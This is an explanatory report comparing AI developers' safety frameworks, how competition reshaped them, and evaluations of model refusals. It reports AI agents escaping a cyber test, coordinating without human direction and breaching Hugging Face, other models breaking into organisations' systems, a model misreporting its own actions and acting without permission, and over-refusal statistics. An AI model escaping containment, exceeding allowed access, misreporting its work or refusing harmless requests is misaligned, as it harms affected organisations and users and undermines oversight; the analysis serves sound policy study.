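Anthropic illustrates its number with a calculation that assumes developers normally train with three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently. This gives a ninefold "effective scaleup" per year. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. On the same assumptions, five years of progress in one would mean a gain of 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000 times. OpenAI instead measures the time between generations of models, so the conversion is rough, but AI research could clearly pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's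 Critical level.

OpenAI's High level probably comes earlier than either. Giving every researcher a capable assistant could raise their output without doubling the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic (2026) clarified this distinction in April because its previous wording could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

Anthropic made another revision in July. It decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only restored progress to its usual rate, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. The tools would have doubled the pace in that case, but Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It acknowledged that the idea had proved difficult to define precisely.

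In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. Its filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, Anthropic had stated with some uncertainty in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the card assesses one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

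The same facts could lead to a different result at Google DeepMind. Its acceleration trigger applies when AI has already sped up progress, so a doubling that the company only expected would not count. Anthropic's version gives more warning, but outsiders may find it harder to check, since they would have to judge a forecast based largely on internal data. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring that, once a model crosses the threshold, at least one outside reviewer examine any risk report whose public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

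### Other American developers

Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Their rules vary even more than those of the three leading developers.

| Developer and date | What the rule measures | Trigger for automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model would help bring about a specified catastrophe, through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons | No |
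| Microsoft, February 2025 | Ability in weapons development, cyberattacks and autonomous work, on a scale from low to critical | Yes, as part of autonomy |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether the model gives material help with weapons or cyberattacks, or can automate AI research | Yes |
| Nvidia, 2025 | A risk score that combines the model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | How the finished system behaves in tests | No |

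Meta's most serious level applies only if a model would *uniquely* enable the catastrophe. This in effect adopts the argument from marginal risk, because even a very capable model does not reach that level if other tools would do just as well. Meta's rule therefore becomes harder to trigger as other developers release more dangerous models. OpenAI's rule for biology does not, because it compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline.

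xAI set numerical limits on behaviour. Its system should answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted requests in a test, and should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. These limits have the advantage that outsiders could check them. But a very dangerous model could pass by refusing reliably, and a weak one could fail while posing little risk. The limit on restricted requests also means much less once a developer releases the weights.

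Amazon's framework is closest in form to those of the leading three. It covers the same main dangers and bars the company from deploying a model that exceeds a threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Microsoft's is similar, although its four-step scale leaves more to the judgment of the people assigning the rating. Nvidia's score takes into account how people will use a model. This suits a company whose models often become parts of other firms' products, but it makes the score hard to compare with a threshold based on ability alone.

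### What Chinese developers have published

Chinese companies have published fewer safety rules of this kind. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. The commitments do not set capability thresholds or specify what a company should do if a model becomes dangerous. DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its control system are unusually informative, but reporting test results does not commit the company to any particular response.

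The most detailed Chinese framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. It sets a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line, which marks a risk the two organisations consider intolerable. To decide where a model stands, assessors consider what it can do, who might misuse it (or whether it might itself act harmfully), and where it will run.

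This approach resembles Google DeepMind's more than OpenAI's, because an ability counts only if it is part of a plausible route to harm. The same model could be below the yellow line when offered as a restricted service and above it when released openly, which fits the idea that protection should depend on how a model is released.

Shanghai AI Laboratory then applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models. It found that no model had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or automated AI research. It could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The models were from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show that the framework is specific enough to use.

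The framework is not binding. It can recommend that Alibaba or DeepSeek withhold a model that crosses a red line, but neither company signed the 2024 commitments to do so. But American companies also write their own thresholds and can change them, so the difference in how firmly the rules bind is smaller than the number of documents on each side suggests.

### Two comparisons of twelve frameworks

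METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it updated in December 2025. The twelve are the eight American developers discussed above, plus Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver; none is from mainland China.

METR read the documents and set passages on the same subject side by side. Its list of elements includes capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The list also covers how thoroughly and how often companies test, who is accountable for decisions, and how companies update their rules.

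The comparison is useful for seeing what developers think a framework should contain, but less so for judging whether the contents match, because two companies can both have "a cyber threshold" and mean quite different things by it. Even basic coverage varies. In the versions described here, five of the eight American developers have a trigger for automated AI research (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon).

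Stelling and colleagues went further and scored the same number of frameworks. They turned risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and evaluates, and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These low scores come from a demanding comparison. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice and many accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A company that adopted every leading practice already found among its peers would score 54%, triple the median, so a typical company could improve its framework a great deal by copying what its competitors have already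 written.

The 54% comes from combining the best parts of twelve documents, and no company has shown that it can carry out all of them together. The total also depends on how the researchers weighted the criteria, but frameworks that leave out many subjects would probably score poorly under other weights too. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies make vague promises, it is often hard to predict what they will decide or to tell afterwards whether they kept them. Vagueness matters more now that some laws rely on these documents.

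A high score does not necessarily mean that a company's rules are strict. A company could do well on many criteria by describing a very permissive threshold in detail, explaining who approves exceptions and publishing a testing schedule. It could outscore a company that refuses to release anything remotely dangerous but publishes only one page about its policy.

### Documents and conduct

Scoring documents also can't show what companies do, and there are examples of practice both ahead of the text and behind it.

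OpenAI went beyond its April 2025 framework during 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when more time was needed to meet its standards. A comparison based only on the 2025 framework would miss these changes. But outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of them, and the company can more easily drop a practice that it hasn't written into a rule.

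In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that its practice had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The delay probably did little harm, but weak testing is more worrying because it can make a model look less capable than it is and hide that it has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

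Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that reports no lapses may have followed its rules or may not have checked. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

Choosing which document to score has also become harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It applies to models released outside the company and only in some cases to models used internally. The company's *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, so neither document is complete on its own.

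The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, tries to grade AI developers on both their documents and their conduct. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts considers published policies, test results, companies' survey answers and other evidence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored higher than a D on preparing for risks to human survival.

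The institute wants much stricter control of AI, and its letter grades hide a lot of judgement, so the exact grades don't deserve much weight. Companies that disclose more also give the graders more to reward. Notably, in the lower half of the table, the panel gave Meta, xAI and DeepSeek the same overall grade, even though Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks and DeepSeek had not.

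## How rivals' behaviour has changed a developer's rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now all refer to other developers in their safety frameworks. Anthropic went furthest by withdrawing, in February 2026, a promise to stop on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, largely because it couldn't count on its rivals to do the same. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic carried on. Economic models of a race would predict something like Anthropic's decision, but they explain OpenAI's less easily.

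### Clauses about other developers

In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not raise the overall level of risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI uses the concept of "marginal risk", which makes its risk assessment depend on other developers.

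This clause allows but does not require OpenAI to change its rules in response to competition. Other parts of the same revision had no obvious connection to rivals. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of the framework and into other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. The revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Competition could explain the shorter reviews, but so could automation, which OpenAI's head of preparedness credited with striking "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

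Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says its measures would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues). This is the weakest-link argument, which holds fully only if everyone a strict provider turns away goes elsewhere. The statement doesn't change what Google DeepMind itself will do.

In February 2026, Anthropic described AI safety as a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while the others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic changed its promises as a result.

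### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied each level of ability to a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic kept that basic promise through version 2.2 and replaced it in version 3.0.

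| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Standard of protection | An acceptable level of risk from its own models, whatever rivals do | A plan for the company, and a stricter standard that it recommends for the whole industry |
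| Future safeguards | Required levels, with the higher ones mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, in addition to its general argument about collective action. One was that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty about the risk made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

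It also blamed a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness over safety rules, and said a single company might be unable to provide the protection its higher levels required. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

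Competition made Anthropic's old promise harder to keep, even where the obstacle was technical. The RAND finding is about technology and would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. But a company without rivals could wait until better security existed, while Anthropic expected to lose its place at the frontier if it waited. GovAI also identifies collective action as Anthropic's main justification.

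Still, Anthropic was responding to a forecast. It acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It had also introduced its ASL-3 protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, alone and at a reasonable cost. So when Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 3.0, it could still afford its safeguards, and the promise had not yet become expensive to keep.

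In *The Voluntary Brake*, The AI Monitor objected that a voluntary brake "works only while the driver consents" and that Anthropic had given up the hard stop that set its policy apart. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that it could have kept the hard stop by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but this would have defeated the purpose. It preferred to state openly what it could promise to do on its own.

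That reply is a better defence against a charge of dishonesty than against one of weakness. Anthropic says it built better filters because it needed them to comply with the old rules. Public goals may have a similar effect, but a company can miss a goal and still release its model.

Version 3.0 also contains three promises that depend on competitors, and they are still part of version 3.4. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

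- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
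- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has not promised to wait when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, the situation in which a race does the most damage. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. This is a weakness because the first two promises require strong evidence about what rivals are building and how well they protect it, and rivals keep much of that secret.

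Rivals' behaviour can also make rules stricter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its example worked. The timing is consistent with this, but governments also wanted safety commitments from the same companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but competition for staff is a plausible reason for copying a rival's safeguards, and it is missing from the race models.

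### The marginal risk ratchet

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for arguments based on marginal risk. Each such argument can be sound while the total risk keeps growing.

Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may be at most 5% riskier than the riskiest model already available. If the first model has a risk of 100, the second may have a risk of 105. The third may have a risk of 110.25, because its developer compares it with the second. After n further releases, the accepted level is

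100 × 1.05<sup>n</sup>.

After ten further releases it is 163, a rise of 63%, and after fifteen it has more than doubled, although no developer has broken the rule. A fixed limit of 20% above the first model's level would have blocked the fifth model, which reaches about 122.

The size of the effect depends on the allowance, how fully developers use it, and whether the comparison level can ever fall. With steps of 1%, ten releases raise the level by only about 10%. The developer of a closed-weight model can withdraw it or improve its filters, and everyone else should then have to meet a stricter comparison. The level is much harder to lower with open weights, because copies of the riskiest model stay in circulation.

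The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, which OpenAI made for gpt-oss, is that withholding something people can already get protects nobody. Withholding a second, similar model also deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. The second model's developer may even have better safeguards than the first's, in which case users who switch would be safer.

This defence is strongest when the two models are substitutes. An attacker who would have to jailbreak the first model, or run it on expensive hardware, gains from a second one that is easier to use. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to overestimate how dangerous existing models are.

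Both companies put some limits on the argument. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would stop the accepted level of risk from ratcheting up if the company could apply it exactly. But tests of dangerous abilities are too imprecise to detect a 5% increase reliably, so each in a series of small increases could look like no change. Anthropic relies on disclosure and approval. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the risk report. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the argument more visible, but they don't limit how far the accepted level of risk can rise.

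### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had reached the internet and coordinated with one another without human direction, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

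The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. They said each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI then slowed down several times without waiting for others to do the same.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
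|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | Runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Securing its research systems |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Time to improve monitoring, security and evidence of good behaviour |
| From August | Much of the work on Astra, until it met stricter security rules | Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks |
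| September, until 1 October | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Announced 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its instructions |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these pauses. The company also estimated that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. It told reporters that customers would not pay for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

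OpenAI could not assume that its rivals would follow. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had published a risk report and argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

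This is reasonably good evidence that companies sometimes act alone. In one of the race models, a loss of 1.5% is enough to stop a company from slowing down alone, and OpenAI probably gave up more than that in the short run. The pause on Astra work is particularly informative because OpenAI had written the Critical threshold before it built Astra, and it followed the rule when it stood to lose by doing so.

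But the pauses were short and partial. Altman had said in August that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon, and it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of its August announcement. The September pause lasted less than two weeks. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the August effort looked genuine but said its duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. A two-week pause is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a six-month delay while a rival took its customers.

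OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. A company whose agents break into other businesses risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, whatever its rivals are doing. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation well. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, both faults that customers would dislike. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

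Although the pauses served OpenAI's own interests, they suggest that the harm an accident would do to a company can sometimes outweigh the pressure to keep up with rivals. Askell and colleagues explain the care that companies take in other industries the same way. As in those industries, this incentive is better at preventing faults that annoy customers than misuse that harms strangers.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

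In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face intrusion showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

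Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down, but within a month a rival's accident had helped to change its position. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident "had happened to them". A rival's failure can show a company what might go wrong with its own systems, whereas in the race models a rival tends to be a competitor to beat.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step lets outsiders check what the company does, but it doesn't slow progress. Amodei wanted any slowdown to be coordinated, which follows the logic of version 3.0.

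He also wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China and supported restricting exports of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Competition with China therefore limits how much slowing he would accept, even if every American company agreed to slow down.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The day before, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported that he had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman added the day after his reply that companies did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption.

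Other replies were vaguer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He connected it with his company's proposal for an industry standards body. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, so his endorsement may have been partly commercial. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta seemed to be heading in the opposite direction. In August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted it with OpenAI.

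Only Altman's reply contained a specific commitment. It was a small burden on OpenAI compared with a long pause, but it is a clear case of one company matching another's safety measure within a day. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a safety decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. By the end of 2026, both companies had slowed some of their work and were asking for common rules.

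### The charge that safety calls protect incumbents

Some critics doubt that these appeals are mainly about safety. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, have argued that the appeals protect incumbents. Large companies can more easily afford the expensive tests and security that rules may require, and a slowdown can help whoever is ahead stay ahead.

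Anthropic's situation in September gave this charge some force. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

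The charge fits some of the evidence better than the rest. OpenAI slowed down when, on Karpf's account, it was losing ground to Anthropic, and a company that is behind gains little from stopping alone. A pause that binds only the leaders may also help smaller developers catch up. But a uniform testing requirement could protect large companies if it applied to small developers whose models pose little risk. Anthropic has said that any outside body that reviews safety arguments should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs, but whether that happens depends on how governments write the rules.

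The critics have interests too. Cohere is much smaller than the companies calling for pacing and would gain from lighter rules. It also scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of twelve safety frameworks. Neither these facts nor Anthropic's share sale settles whether Gomez or Amodei is right. A rule can help an incumbent and also reduce a serious risk, so it is more useful to judge each rule by its cost to a small developer and the harm it would prevent.

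### Stated reasons and actual causes

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. Developers have a reason to blame their rivals when they weaken a rule, because this makes the decision look forced. When they pause, they have a reason to emphasise safety, even if they also needed to repair their systems or reassure investors.

Anthropic, for example, relaxed two of its safety rules in 2024 and 2025. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six, saying that three months had left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to the kinds of risk the standard was meant to address.

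Both explanations are plausible, and neither mentions competition. But the two changes made the rules easier to meet while rivals were releasing models quickly. The published record can't show whether Anthropic would have made the same changes without those rivals.

A developer's decision often has several causes at once. Shortly before OpenAI paused in August, it had a serious security failure, discovered that Astra might be more dangerous than it expected, and lost several senior safety staff. By September it was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. A company in that position might give up less by delaying a large training run than it would at another time.

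The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only decisions that companies announced or reporters discovered. A developer that quietly shortens its testing after a rival's launch, or considers a risky release and decides against it, leaves no new version of a policy to compare. Internal emails and drafts from before and after a rival's release would be better evidence, as would records of how testing time changed as competitors got closer. Without such evidence, competition can be treated as one likely cause of Anthropic's revision and safety as one likely reason for OpenAI's pauses, but neither is proven.

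## How differently deployed models behave in the same tests

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal emails, but they can send the same requests to several models and compare the responses. By late 2026 many groups had done this and found large differences between models, and sometimes between two tests of the same model. Readers can therefore learn little from a result unless they know what the test counted.

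### Two evaluations of GLM-5.2

In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model a few months behind leading closed ones. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either research or an attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

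The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes three tests of the model's safeguards:

- CAISI sent 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best.
- In ten longer tasks, the model worked as an agent and tried to turn known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never refused.
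- It answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two evaluations. CAISI stated a bad purpose in its 30 requests but not in its exploit tasks. Helping to build an exploit isn't always a mistake, because security staff also build them, for example to find out how serious a flaw is. But an attacker who doesn't state the purpose gets the same help.

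CAISI's comparison also reflects how people get access to each model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models as public services with their filters on. This is the right comparison for assessing the risk from an attacker who would run GLM-5.2 privately, but Z.ai's own service might refuse more requests.

Refusals can also interfere with measuring what a model can do. CAISI avoided the problem SaferAI had with Claude by using versions of the American models without the outside filters when it tested their abilities.

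Such results can become outdated quickly. By August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How a stated purpose changes the answer

A pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, measured how stated intent affected compliance. The testers wrote requests for help with terrorism, each in three versions with the same technical content. One version stated a wish to cause harm, one gave no purpose, and one was framed as a question from a researcher. The models complied with 17% of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those framed as research.

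A safe model might reasonably answer a few more questions from people who say they are researchers, because some of them are. But anyone can say this, and a model that sees only one message can't verify it.

Refusals can be hard to count. In the same test, the models fully refused 57% of the requests, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Counting by opening sentences alone would have given a refusal rate of 72%.

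Open-weight models did not always do worse. Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest alongside Anthropic's Claude, and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was close behind. The ranking compares the models as released, before anyone had tried to remove their refusals.

The testers sent single messages with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably get more help. They graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model. That is enough to show a large effect of wording across the group, but not to rank similar models reliably.

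### Refusing too much and refusing too little

A refusal rate combines refusals that prevent harm with refusals that only annoy people. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, separated the two in an audit of 21 open-weight models. They measured two error rates:

- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.
- The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives an unsafe answer. A response that engages with a harmful request but contains nothing unsafe does not count as an error.

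The first two columns of figures below come from OR-Bench, one of the four benchmarks in the audit. The last two apply those rates to a hypothetical million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 111,000 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 8,000 | 2 |
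| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 2,600 | 297 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 407,000 | 117 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 95,000 | 0 |

Airavata, a model from India, refused far more requests than the others in the table and still gave many unsafe answers. Qwen refused harmless requests less often than Llama and also helped with harmful ones less often. Across all 21 models, these two error rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03).

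OR-Bench deliberately uses harmless requests that look dangerous, so over-refusal should be much rarer in ordinary use than the example suggests. Most of the models are small, and several are old. The benchmarks mostly cover offensive or sensitive speech, and a model that handles hate speech well may still be too permissive with requests about pathogens.

The graders were also AI models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. They largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were harmful. This makes the harmful compliance rates less certain, especially because both graders judged models from their own families.

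Al Hasan and Biswas also found that behaviour varied less within model families than between them. On ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, over-refusal rose only from 6.62% to 8.61% between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Every generation of Qwen models refused few harmless requests. They conclude that the training a developer adds after a model has learned language affects this behaviour more than the model's size or architecture does.

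That is a plausible explanation for differences between developers, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. With only a few generations per family, chance alone would produce differences between families at least as large as these about 7% of the time for over-refusal and 14% for harmful compliance.

### Requests with no agreed right answer

Models also differ on requests where it isn't clear what a good answer would be. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such requests to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave.

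The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. A model can follow the instruction or protect the business, but it can't fully do both. The researchers then added versions of the requests slanted towards each value, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

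Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the scenario's two values. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the value that divided the models more. They counted 1.5 or above as high, which is the standard deviation when half the models strongly favour a value (6) and the other half are neutral (3).

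In a subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini emotional depth. OpenAI's o3 refused outright most often, while Claude models usually explained why they refused.

Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often differed from nearly all the other models, Grok 4 by complying with requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by declining them. Grok 4 told an undecided voter whom to vote for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other Claude models declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father.

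OpenAI trains all its models to follow one specification, yet the five tested often disagreed. In 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, graders found that all five had possibly breached the specification, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The graders, three AI models from different companies, often interpreted the rules differently. Developers that agree on a common rule could therefore still end up with models that behave differently.

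Zhang and colleagues selected scenarios on which models disagreed, so these figures don't describe everyday use. The models that wrote the scenarios also refused to produce many of the most dangerous ones, so the study provides little evidence about serious biological or chemical misuse.

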